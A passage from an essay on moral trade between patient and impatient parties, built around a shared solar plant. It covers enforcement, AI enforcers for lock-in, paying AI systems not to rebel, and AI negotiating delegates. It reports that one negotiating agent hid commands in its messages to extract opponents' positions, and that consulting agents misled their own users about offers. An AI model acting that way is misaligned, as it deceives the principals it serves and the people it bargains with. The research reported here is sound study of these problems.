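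An imaginary deal also has no definite terms. Tom might have agreed to pay $1 million or half that, depending on how much the parties knew at the imagined moment of agreement, so someone who chooses that moment today can choose who wins. An actual promise has a date and a price, and the other side may have given something up because of it. Imaginary deals therefore seem much less binding than real ones, and donors who want the gains from trade should write their deals down before the evidence arrives.

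### Paying for what everyone values a little

Trade between two equal parties with linear values can at most double what each one gets, but Forethought's essay on moral public goods describes a way for large groups to gain far more. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it for a private project, such as simulations of themselves, or for something everyone values, such as a flourishing civilisation. Each owner values a galaxy used for their own project at 1,000, a galaxy used for the shared project at 1, and a galaxy used for someone else's private project at nothing.

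| | Everyone else funds private projects | Everyone else funds the shared project |
|---|---|---|
| This owner funds a private project | 1,000 | 1,000,999 |
| This owner funds the shared project | 1 | 1,000,000 |

If everyone switches from private projects to the shared one, each owner's value rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000. But whatever the others do, each owner gets 999 more by keeping their private project. This tempts owners to free-ride, which means benefiting from the shared project without contributing to it, and if they all do so, there is no shared project.

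Preventing human extinction is a moral public good that people with short-term and long-term views can both support. Those with long-term views may value it for the sake of future generations, and those with short-term views may value it because they want to survive.

Governments usually solve the free-rider problem with taxes. Forethought favours spreading power widely while letting a government tax people for shared projects they vote for, but some people will then have to pay for projects they do not value. Voluntary contracts would avoid this, but Forethought has found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared project, so that they had no reason to contribute. Social pressure works best in communities of hundreds or thousands, which may be too small.

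Coordination can favour an aim that only some people share over one that everyone shares. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a unit of benefit to the nation 100 times as much as a unit of something that all 10 billion people value, and a billion compatriots feel the same way. Working with those compatriots is then worth ten times as much to the nationalist as working with everyone. By the same arithmetic, people alive now might jointly fund benefits for their own century and leave little for the far future.

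The result also depends on people's preferences. Forethought points out that people today often seem to spend a fixed share of their money on shared causes, however much good each dollar does. If they continued to do so, coordination would make shared projects much cheaper but wouldn't increase spending on them. Someone could come to spend this way by using Nash bargaining to divide their money between their selfish and moral preferences. A grant-maker that gives each worldview a fixed share of its budget behaves similarly, which limits what it can gain from moral trade.

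Spreading power can reduce spending on shared projects. Suppose 10 billion people have $10,000 each, and each wants to buy $5,000 of private goods before funding a shared project. Together they spend $50 trillion on private goods and $50 trillion on the project. A dictator with the same preferences and all $100 trillion would spend $5,000 on private goods and the rest on the project. Among the preferences it checked, Forethought found that spreading power sometimes reduced spending on shared projects, but coordination never did.

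### How many value systems should hold power

In April 2026, Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimated that 10,000 to a million people should hold power for the future to turn out close to the best possible, if they differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen people do today.

One reason is that a larger group is more likely to include a rare altruist who has the right values and will devote most of their resources to them. The essay assumes that these values are linear. Like a small exotic party in Nardo's example, such an altruist could get distant galaxies in exchange for little, unless rivals wanted them for something incompatible. The other main reason is that a larger group can more easily justify funding a shared project. The table shows both effects, assuming that one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival. It also uses Forethought's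 guess that people value shared projects somewhere between a millionth as much as their private projects and just as much, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely.

| People holding power | Average share of the best possible future, from altruists | Chance that a shared project is worth funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 67% |
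| 1,000,000 | 50% | 100% |

Larger groups are also more likely to include someone who would destroy everything. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one person could do this. If one person could, adding people to the altruist model would stop helping once the group reached about 10,000.

These numbers are very uncertain. Forethought's estimate of how common altruists are ranges from one person in four to one in a million. Forethought also suspects that the best number of people sharing power is higher than its models suggest, partly because they leave out the unfairness of concentrated power. The case against rule by one person or a small clique is much stronger than the case for any particular number. A group that seizes power together would probably hold similar views, and so have fewer opportunities to trade.

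### Fairness, future people and regret

A deal that gives one side 99% of the stars can still pass one test of fairness, which is that neither side would rather have the other's share. The deal in Nardo's example passes because each side values its own share at 100 and the other's at 1. People who owned nothing to begin with have a much stronger complaint, since they have no share to compare and a trade between the owners does nothing for them. Their complaint is a reason to divide the original claims more fairly, but not to stop people from trading them.

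A deal also affects people who are not yet born. Ord accepts that a moral trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it, but thinks this is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade. Many trades will also help outsiders. This is only partly reassuring, because the unborn cannot trade. The patient party may represent them, but someone who wants the most total wellbeing may not want what they would choose for themselves.

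If future people had a right to reopen the deal, the patient party would have little reason to give up anything early. A safer option is to keep some resources out of the deal. If the solar plant's owners let the people alive each year allocate a tenth of that year's output, they could trade the rest on the same terms. With linear values, each owner would get 90% as much as before.

People may also sell something they later come to value, since their wants may grow as they reflect or become richer. Suppose Nardo's mundane party thinks it might one day adopt the exotic party's values, and counts its present and possible future values equally. Trading all its distant resources for nearby ones gives it 100 if its values stay the same and 1 if they change, while keeping an equal split gives it 50.5 either way. Selling is better on average if the chance of a change is below one half. At a 20%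 chance, selling is worth about 80 on average. A more cautious seller could keep some of the distant galaxies or sell them with a right to buy them back, though buyers would pay less for galaxies they might have to return.

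## Making deals hold over long periods

Under the 30-year deal for the solar plant, the impatient party receives all the energy first and then must give it up permanently. On the day of the handover, keeping the deal is worth 0 to that party, and returning to an equal split is worth 0.50. The patient party has nothing left to offer it. Unless something stops the impatient party, it will break the deal, and a patient party that expects this will never give up its half of the early energy.

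No schedule works if the impatient party can return to an equal split whenever it likes. This includes smoother schedules, in which the impatient party hands over a little more each year, or the two alternate, so that it always has something to look forward to.

### Why no schedule solves the problem

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party still prefers to keep at every later date, with no outside enforcer. Let x(t) be the impatient party's share of the output at time t. Let V(t) be the value it places, at that time, on everything it still expects to receive, with all the energy from then on counting as 1. Its discount rate is b (5%) and the patient party's is a (1%). V(t) rises as later energy gets closer and falls as the party uses up what it was expecting:

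V′(t) = b × (V(t) − x(t)), so x(t) = V(t) − V′(t) / b

The patient party values the impatient party's stream of energy at a∫e^(−at)x(t)dt, over all future time. Substituting for x(t) and integrating by parts turns this into:

(a/b) × V(0) + (1 − a/b) × a∫e^(−at)V(t)dt

The second term contains an average of V(t) over all future dates, because the weights a × e^(−at) add up to 1. With these discount rates, the expression is 20% of V(0) plus 80% of that average. The impatient party keeps the deal only if V(t) never falls below one half, and in that case the expression cannot fall below one half either. So by the patient party's reckoning, the impatient party gets at least half of the plant's value, which leaves at most half for the patient party and means that no self-enforcing deal helps both.

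The trade still fails with diminishing returns. If the impatient party dislikes lean years, then by the same argument it must receive at least half of the energy on average, using the patient party's weights. That leaves the patient party with at most half on average, so if it also dislikes lean years, it can do no better than a steady half.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, studied two-player repeated games in general. When both players discount at the same rate and are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible division that gives each at least what it could secure alone. Unequal discount rates let them trade across time and reach outcomes that are not feasible with equal rates. But Lehrer and Pauzner found that many of these trades cannot be an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The plant shows why extra patience need not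 help. If the rates were 0.5% and 0.1%, everything would happen ten times more slowly, and the impatient party would face the same temptation.

Nearly all pairs in the Princeton experiment by Agranov and colleagues managed to trade when one player was much more patient than the other, because neither player could gain by breaking the agreement. The impatient player still earned 1 point a round after the handover, and mismatched choices earned nothing. A player acting alone could guarantee an average of only 6/7 of a point, by choosing at random with a 6/7 chance of taking the less ambitious action. At the plant, by contrast, the impatient party can take back half the output without the patient party's cooperation.

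### How much enforcement is enough

The proof assumes that a breach always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds only some of the time, restoring the equal split, and that otherwise the handover goes ahead. An attempt costs the impatient party nothing, so it always tries. If both sides know the odds and choose the date by Nash's rule, starting from an equal split, they get:

| Chance that a breach succeeds | Handover after | Impatient party | Patient party |
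|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.5 years | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 28.5 years | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 20.9 years | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 10.2 years | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 100% | No deal | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even weak enforcement preserves some of the gains from trade, and fairly good enforcement preserves most of them. The parties can also avoid the fight over the handover by letting the impatient party keep a small share of output permanently, which is probably the safeguard that sacrifices the least. A 20% chance of half the output is worth 10% of the output, so they could set that share at 10% after year 28.5. Their payoffs would be the same as in the table, and the impatient party would no longer gain by breaking the deal.

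### Courts and trusts

Within a country, courts usually enforce deals. Over long periods, they may not survive or may stop enforcing old contracts. If there is a 1% chance each year that the legal order collapses and the owners fall back on an equal split, the effect is like adding one percentage point to both discount rates. The handover dates that suit both sides then run from about year 12 to year 35, instead of from 14 to 69. With a 5% yearly chance of collapse, they run only from year 7 to year 12.

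Some legal arrangements have lasted for generations. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. He asked the cities to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen, spend most of the proceeds after 100 years and let the rest grow for another century. Both funds survived the full 200 years, although the managers ran short of suitable borrowers and invested much of the money elsewhere. By the early 1990s Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, less than the roughly £4 million Franklin had forecast for each.

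Franklin gave up the money at the start, so his plan, unlike the solar deal, didn't depend on someone who had already benefited giving up something valuable a century later. The plant's owners could copy this by transferring the plant to a trust on the first day, with instructions to deliver the energy to one party for 30 years and to the other afterwards. To break the deal, the impatient party would then have to gain control of the trustees or change the law. The survival of Franklin's two funds is weak evidence that this would work, because people remember the trusts that lasted and a few million dollars wasn't much of a temptation.

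A trust can hold only what its founders already own. In its essay on locking in agreements early, Forethought considers deals over resources in space, where much depends on how people come to own them. If governments auction stars, the parties can put present wealth in escrow and let the winner bid with it. If a government gives every citizen an equal claim after the deal, present wealth may be a tiny part of the total, and the parties would need to pledge income they do not yet have. Common-law courts generally do not let people sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet. If nobody can own or sell the resources, the parties could trade only influence over how others use them. Selling votes is illegal in most democracies, though Forethought notes that swapping them is effectively legal in the United States.

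### Possession and force

Parties with no court to enforce their deals, such as great powers, have to rely on what each can physically do to the other. Each side can keep what it holds if defenders have a large advantage, but no division is safe if attackers do. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), suggests that star systems may be so easy to defend that their first owners could keep them indefinitely, unless they chose to sell or give them away. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them, but a civilisation that had already invented everything useful would face no new methods of attack.

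Strong defences help to maintain a division by place, which needs no handover, but they undermine a division by date. At the solar plant, the impatient party holds the plant in year 30, and strong defences would let it keep all of the output instead of half. It also has reason to neglect the plant as the handover approaches, because the patient party will suffer the losses from any later breakdown. The patient party would need the right to inspect and repair the plant long before it received any energy.

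One remedy is for each side to stay vulnerable to the other. If the patient party could disable the plant at any time, a breach might leave the impatient party with nothing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty applied this principle by limiting defences against nuclear weapons, so that neither superpower could attack without exposing itself to retaliation. But after a breach, the patient party would prefer half of a working plant to a ruined one, so the impatient party might not believe the threat.

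Forethought also considers splitting one large agreement into many small steps. Two powers would grow in proportion to each other and respond to each small violation before it became decisive. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, no single breach settles the contest, and both care enough about future cooperation. Arms control treaties such as SALT and START relied on satellites and inspections to meet the first condition. The approach suits a permanent division of resources, in which each side always has something to lose, but it is poorly suited to the solar deal because the impatient party has no future cooperation to protect after the handover. Impatience also weakens deterrence. A penalty that begins 20 years after a breach loses 63% of its force for the impatient party, compared with 18% for the patient one.

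Parties could instead agree for a limited time and renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible, since the signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But whichever side has grown stronger by the time of the review can demand better terms, and both sides may start competing for a stronger bargaining position as the review approaches, which could cause the original agreement to collapse early. With short terms, the solar plant's owners would also lose most of their gains, just as they would by bargaining one decade at a time.

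### AI systems that carry out the agreement

People die, their successors reinterpret what they signed, and officials take bribes. An AI system might avoid all three problems. MacAskill summarises an argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, about how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would take four steps:

- Train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
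- Give the system the means to enforce it, for example by making every military and police robot obey it.
- Store copies of the system in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
- Reload the original copy from time to time to check that later versions, which have gone on learning, still have the same goal.

The last step deals with the drift that affects human institutions. MacAskill compares this step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

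Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, but each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. That would take a much better understanding of what goes on inside AI systems, and some assurance that neither side was hiding any. In their earlier essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill even suggest that superintelligence could allow "iron-clad contracts".

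An AI enforcer could also make threats of retaliation believable. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system was meant to launch a nuclear strike even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Forethought imagines a subtler version that would answer small violations with small penalties, even when retaliating no longer served anyone's interests. Each side might also install a system that could damage its own assets if it broke the deal. If the patient party could inspect the impatient party's system, it could count on that party to leave on time. But inspecting the system may be as hard as checking whether the other party is keeping the agreement.

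A jointly built enforcer would avoid some of this duplication. Forethought describes an impartial military force run by AI systems that the United States and China designed together. In the past, any police force strong enough to restrain great powers would itself have been the most valuable target to capture. Designers might be able to make an AI system's motives tamper-proof and easy to check, which is impossible with a human general. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of these methods could work, but accepts that leaders may find them too strange and untested to rely on.

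The solar deal would be comparatively easy to automate, because the central instruction is to switch the output from one party to the other on a given date. The difficulties would come from unforeseen questions that the contract doesn't cover, such as who owns the extra energy if somebody doubles the size of the plant in year 25.

### Merging the parties' goals

If two agents came to want the same thing, neither would have a reason to cheat the other. A LessWrong page on "values handshakes" presents this as a way for superintelligent AI systems to trade, and quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander. An AI system from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and another from the Andromeda Galaxy wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war would consume resources that could have become either, and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. Both systems might also be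 able to predict the winner, which would make fighting pointless. In a values handshake, each would replace its goal with a shared one that gave some weight to both paperclips and thumbtacks.

The merged goal has to take a particular form when the parties discount at different rates. To reproduce the 30-year handover, an agent would count each unit of energy in year t as:

3.3 × e^(−0.05 × t) if the impatient party receives it

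e^(−0.01 × t) if the patient party receives it

The merged agent must count years from the day of the merger. If it restarted the count whenever it made a new plan, it would never make the handover. So the two sides would have to check that the shared goal contains a fixed start date, and that nothing the agent later learns would reset it.

Human powers could try something similar by building one AI system together. In the comments on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), one reader proposes that the United States and China jointly build a superintelligence in which each has some influence, as parties do in a parliament. The reader expects moral trades to be easier within one agent than between two camps, which might threaten or fight each other as they spread into space. Another reader calls the proposal essentially a values handshake and adds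 that a merged power could present a united front to alien civilisations. A third would much prefer the two countries to agree not to build superintelligence until people broadly agree that they know how to make it safe.

A completed merger would solve the enforcement problem, but the parties would need to trust each other until then. Whichever side gave up its old goal first would be vulnerable to the other, and either could hide a copy of its former self. Gradual mergers reduce this risk. Forethought points to the European Union, whose early members combined their trade policy, competition rules and other functions step by step, partly so that mutual dependence would make war less thinkable.

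### Promises to AI systems

People who offer to pay an AI system later for good behaviour now are in the same position as the impatient owner in the solar deal, because they benefit first and owe payment afterwards. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal to pay risk-averse AI systems not to rebel therefore depends on whether those systems have reason to believe that people will pay.

AI systems already have reason to doubt the deals they are offered, because some offers are fake and developers control what the systems see. Payments due many years ahead give them another reason, because society may change so much by then that nobody feels bound by the promise or has the power to keep it.

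In Forethought's essay on the proposal, Thornley and MacAskill describe increasingly strong commitments. Individuals could make promises, and companies could adopt honesty policies or appoint teams to pay AI systems. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to fulfil AI systems' reasonable requests. The strongest commitment would be a law that lets AI systems own property and sign contracts. The stronger options suit delayed payments better, because a trust that already holds the money does not depend on the goodwill of a company that may have been sold or closed by the time the payment is due.

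None of this helps if the AI system cannot tell a real trust from an invented one. Thornley and MacAskill suggest reserving certain channels for genuine offers and putting evidence of past payments into public records that are hard to forge. They think it will help that the offers are real, since capable systems should be good at working out what is true. That seems right when the system can check a long record of small payments, but it is less convincing for a first payment due in 30 years, because there would be no such record.

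The promise must also specify who will be paid. Many copies of an AI system can run at once, and one copy may or may not care what another receives. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every copy, so that each has a reason to cooperate either way. This is affordable because the sums are small.

### Mistaken deals and later regret

Better enforcement makes bad deals last longer too. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought worries that people could sell their claims on space in the same way, because they do not understand what the claims are worth or are impatient in a way they later regret. If AI has replaced human labour by then, they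 could not earn the wealth back by working.

Courts can already cancel contracts that one side signed under duress, by mistake or on grossly unfair terms, but poor judgement alone is not enough. Forethought suggests that a wiser society might cancel contracts on broader grounds. Its judges would have to distinguish deals that were foolish when they were made from deals that one party merely regrets later. The impatient party will regret the solar deal in year 30, however fair the terms were, because by then it has only losses ahead of it.

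A patient party can accept a substantial risk that a court will overturn the deal. With a handover in year 30, the patient party still does better than under an equal split if the chance that a court will restore the equal split that year is below about 65%. If the court would instead give everything to the impatient party, the limit is about 32%.

Values can change as well as judgements. By year 30, the patient party may have become impatient, or may want the energy for something that neither side imagined. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own preferences precisely. An impatient party could then make its promise believable by giving itself a lasting desire to hand over the plant. But people could also lock in a mistaken belief this way, and might make themselves never want to change it.

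The parties can limit the damage before they sign. Forethought mentions tests of understanding, a cap of perhaps 10% on the share of future resources that anyone can trade away early, and a clause that cancels the deal if an agreed future AI model judges that it was badly conceived. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the same proposal, suggests that the parties could instead agree only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser people to work out the terms later. This would protect them from their own ignorance, but the patient party would give up energy now in return for whatever others later judged fair.

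An expiry date would be a simpler protection, and the solar deal would still work with one. If the handover happens in year 30 and the owners return to an equal split 200 years after signing, the patient party's payoff falls from 0.74 to 0.67 and the impatient party's hardly changes. Even an expiry after 100 years leaves the patient party with 0.56. Parties that discount at all can therefore get most of their gains without binding anyone forever, but a party with no pure time preference cannot, because nearly everything it cares about comes after any expiry date.

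But temporary enforcement may not stay temporary. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for ten years and use that time to find a way to secure it for 20 more, and then for 40. An enforcement system strong enough to make the impatient party leave in year 30 might also be able to keep itself in place in year 200.

### Cooperation without contract or contact

Treutlein considers agents who live too far apart to affect one another, so they cannot sign contracts or punish a breach. The idea that they could cooperate anyway is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It starts from a case in which two AI systems with identical code must each choose, without contact, whether to cooperate or defect. Each system gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Because they run the same code, each system's choice is strong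 evidence of what the other will choose. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should take the action that would be the best news about the world, so both systems should cooperate.

If the universe is large enough, it probably contains agents who reason much as people on Earth do but want different things. A patient civilisation could spend some of its resources on people alive in its own region today, and take its choice to do so as evidence that impatient civilisations elsewhere were setting some aside for their own later generations. Neither side would have to wait for the other to act, and there would be no transfer to enforce. But each would be better off keeping its own resources if its choice were not evidence of what the others choose.

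Treutlein sorts the agents into types, each a combination of values and circumstances. Each agent has beliefs about how common the other types are. If there are very many agents, what an agent achieves in its own region matters little to it compared with what all the others do. A compromise then benefits a type if it expects to gain more from the other types' help than it loses when agents of its own type help them.

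The gains depend heavily on those beliefs. Suppose two types have equal resources, and the value of resources spent on either type's aims rises with their square root. If each agent thinks half of the others are of the other type, the best symmetric compromise is for everyone to devote half their resources to the other type's aims, and each gains about 41%. If each agent thinks only 10% of the others are of the other type, the share of resources falls to about 1.2% and the gain to about 0.6%. The gain shrinks roughly with the square of the proportion they expect to be of the other type, because each side gives less and expects less in return. Treutlein finds that the gain shrinks more slowly with logarithmic returns.

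The agents must also settle on the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein shows that if each agent treats its own choice as evidence about the others, any outcome that improves on everyone acting alone can be an equilibrium, which leaves many possible compromises. The Nash bargaining solution might stand out because it follows from reasonable-looking conditions. But it requires a disagreement point, the outcome if there is no deal, and it is unclear what that is when the agents never negotiate. They might take it to be the result of each agent acting for its own benefit, or of each acting to strengthen its bargaining position. In the second case, some agents can end up worse off than if everyone had acted alone.

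Deals can also break down because some agents may do better by cooperating only with one another, which can leave those outside the group worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein found cases in which the Nash solution is unstable for this reason. If outsiders respond to a breakaway group by pursuing their own interests, there may be no compromise that every possible group would prefer to keep. Agents who cannot communicate would then have to guess which groups the others had joined, and they would never learn whether they were right.

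## AI systems as negotiators for people with different horizons

The solar plant's owners could leave the bargaining to AI in two ways. They could jointly commission one system to run the plant for both of them, or each could send its own AI delegate to negotiate with the other's. A joint system has to serve both owners' aims at once, while a delegate serves only one owner. But a delegate may misunderstand its owner or lose out to a better delegate.

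### One system for both owners

A joint system that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of its principals' utilities wastes gains from trade if the principals disagree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. With equal weights, the robot always splits the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30, so each person gets 20. But if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and no fixed pair of weights does as well for both.

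The second plan is a bet on the colour, and Critch proves that every efficient policy settles bets of this kind. At each step, the system has to give each principal's utility this weight:

starting weight × probability the principal gave to everything the system has observed so far

The system must also use each principal's own beliefs to judge what would be good for that principal. Over time, principals who predicted better get more weight in the system's decisions. If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's weighted sum is correct.

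Different discount rates also shift the weights. The patient owner's weight rises by about 4% a year relative to the impatient owner's, on a schedule both know from the start. A shift caused by predictions depends on what happens, and each owner expects it to favor them.

Suppose the patient owner expects a major solar flare in 10% of years and the impatient owner expects one in 5%. Flares have no effect on the plant. The starting weights are the ones that would produce a 30-year handover if the owners agreed about flares, so the patient owner receives the energy whenever its relative weight is at least 3.3 times what it was at the start. After ten years, its relative weight has changed by these factors:

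| Flares in ten years | From discounting | From predictions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.23 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 2.60 | 3.87 |

Two flares would bring the handover forward by at least 20 years. The energy would return to the impatient owner after another 11 years without a flare, whereas discounting alone would move it only once. If no flare ever came, there would be no handover.

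This seems a strange way to run a power plant, but both owners gain from the bet by their own judgment. I am more worried about bets on the distant future, which nobody can settle for centuries. Until then, a system that follows the rule would reward short-term forecasting, which the patient party may not be especially good at.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests the method in a small grid world with one goal for each principal. One principal believed that every move would succeed, and the other believed that a fifth of moves would go astray. In one run, where every move succeeded, the system first headed for the second principal's goal but turned towards the first principal's after eight moves. The second principal's expected reward then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues point out that a principal in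 this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The plant's impatient owner would be similarly tempted in year 30.

An efficient joint system could also be unfair to one principal. Critch leaves open how to guarantee each principal more than it would get without a deal, and how to stop principals from exaggerating what they could get without one. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests having the parties bargain inside the system, starting from what each would get without a trade. Whichever method the designers choose, the system needs to record how much the weights have changed, much as in Pitis's result on discount rates.

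### A separate delegate for each owner

Language models already negotiate for people, mostly over small things. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so only the instructions differed. The agents bargained over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer in about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

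Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but got less out of each one. Dominant agents got more for themselves but created less value for both sides combined. The agent that claimed the most hid commands in its messages to make opponents reveal their bargaining positions. This trick would be very useful at the solar plant, where each owner gains by hiding its true discount rate. The best all-round agent worked through its strategy before each negotiation, had safeguards against such attacks, and reached agreement 81% of the time.

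In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without consulting anyone once trading began. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these runs and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

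*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a negotiation between patient and impatient parties. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, acted as buyers and sellers in 9,840 negotiations. The agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. In the main experiments, their instructions stated whether each side would lose 10%, 30% or 60% of a deal's value with every round of delay.

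The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, and these stated losses had more influence on who got what than any other factor in the design. But the agents stayed closer to an equal split than theory predicts:

| Lost per round of delay | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 60%, seller 10% | 13% | 40% |
| Buyer 10%, seller 60% | 91% | 71% |

The weakest group of models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest group almost never did. But stronger models did not always bargain better for their own side. Qwen3-Max did worst as a seller against the other two companies' best models. *LLM Rationalis?*, an earlier comparison of four models with human negotiators, found no improvement in negotiating ability with better models.

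None of these experiments varied the principals' time horizons. Liang and Xu varied the cost of prolonging the talks, not how much a principal cares about energy in year 60. No known experiment has delegates divide a long stream of resources for principals with different discount rates, so there is no direct evidence that delegates would find the solar plant's trade.

### How patient and cautious the models are

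If nobody tells a delegate how to treat time and risk, it will fall back on whatever habits it acquired in training. Researchers measure a model's patience the way they measure a person's, by offering a series of choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how they then fit a discount function to the choices and check whether it stays stable in different contexts.

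Often no discount function fits a model's choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices, including those of several reasoning models, did not match consistent discounting. These models may have no discount rate for a principal to correct.

A model may also imitate human impatience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model's explanation for its choices was that it had no use for money and had estimated how impatient a typical person would be. This is weak evidence of how it actually chose, but imitating human impatience would be expensive. Someone who prefers 19 cents now to 20 cents in three weeks is discounting at almost 90% a year.

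The evidence on risk is more consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that all twelve models tested were risk-averse, though to different degrees. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that two models were more risk-averse than the people they were meant to imitate.

Instructions do change models' attitudes to risk. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), models scored in the mid-to-high 20s on a scale of risk-taking with plain instructions, in the low 20s when told to be cautious, and between 30 and 45 when told to be aggressive. Reasoning models responded less predictably. Buchanan and Foster also found that preferences shifted with the wording of the prompt, but that further training could give a model a chosen attitude to risk. Developers would have to check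 such training for side effects, since training for risk aversion has made some models favour quicker rewards.

### A delegate with the wrong discount rate

Suppose the impatient owner discounts at 5% but its delegate acts as if the rate were 10%. The delegate will accept any handover after about year 7, although the owner loses from any handover before year 14. A handover in year 8, for example, would be worth only 0.33 to the owner, compared with 0.50 for an equal split. Under Nash's rule, using the delegate's rate instead of the owner's would move the handover from 32.5 years to 22.5 and reduce the owner's share of value from 0.80 to 0.68. A delegate that discounted at 90% would agree to hand over the plant after about nine months.

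Mistakes by the patient owner's delegate have less predictable effects. If the other side discounts at 5% and the deal follows Nash's rule, the results are:

| Rate the patient owner's delegate uses | Deal | Worth to the patient owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | Impatient owner first, for 32.5 years | 0.72 |
| 3% | Impatient owner first, for 18.1 years | 0.83 |
| 5% | No trade, equal split | 0.50 |
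| 6% | Patient owner first, for 12.7 years | 0.12 |

A delegate that is slightly too impatient helps its patient owner, for the same reason that the owner could gain by overstating its discount rate. Once the delegate's rate exceeds the other side's, it trades in the wrong direction, and the other side has no reason to point out the mistake. The delegate takes the first 12.7 years of energy, which hold only 12% of the plant's value for its owner, and gives up everything afterwards.

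One safeguard is to calculate the offers outside the language model. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent in which an ordinary program does this, using Rubinstein's formula for bargaining over a fixed sum, and a language model only writes the messages. For the plant, the program would need the right discount rate, but it could not drift towards a human rate during the talks.

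### What to tell a delegate

A delegate for either owner would need at least the following:

- The discount rate, as a number. At 1%, a unit of energy in year 30 counts for 0.74 of a unit today, and at 5% it counts for 0.22. The cost of prolonging the talks needs a separate figure, which need not be the true one. Liang and Xu found that sellers did best on average when their agents' instructions stated the true cost, but with five of the nine models, buyers did better by overstating it.
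- The attitude to risk, preferably as a price. In the earlier example, a risk-neutral party should refuse less than 4 certain galaxies for its claim, while a cautious one would take 2.07. A delegate with a model's usual caution might sell the first party's claim for half its value.
- Which resources matter, and how much of one the principal would give up for another. Anthropic's interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.
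- What the delegate may never trade or reveal, kept apart from what the principal would merely prefer. If one delegate treats year 25 as the latest acceptable handover and the other treats year 40 as the earliest, they will miss a deal that both owners want.
- When to come back for consent.

Consulting the user has drawbacks as well as benefits. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could consult a user with agents that had only written instructions, in 11,200 negotiations with eight models. Another language model played the user. Consultation raised the user's payoff by 13.7% on average, and a conversation at the start was enough to produce about half of that gain. But consultation produced no significant gain in the two games that most resemble trades between time horizons, where players divided several kinds of goods that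 they valued differently.

Agents that could consult a user also presented flexible preferences as fixed limits in 17% of negotiations, up from 3%. They misled their own user in 14% of negotiations, for example by misreporting the other side's offer. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

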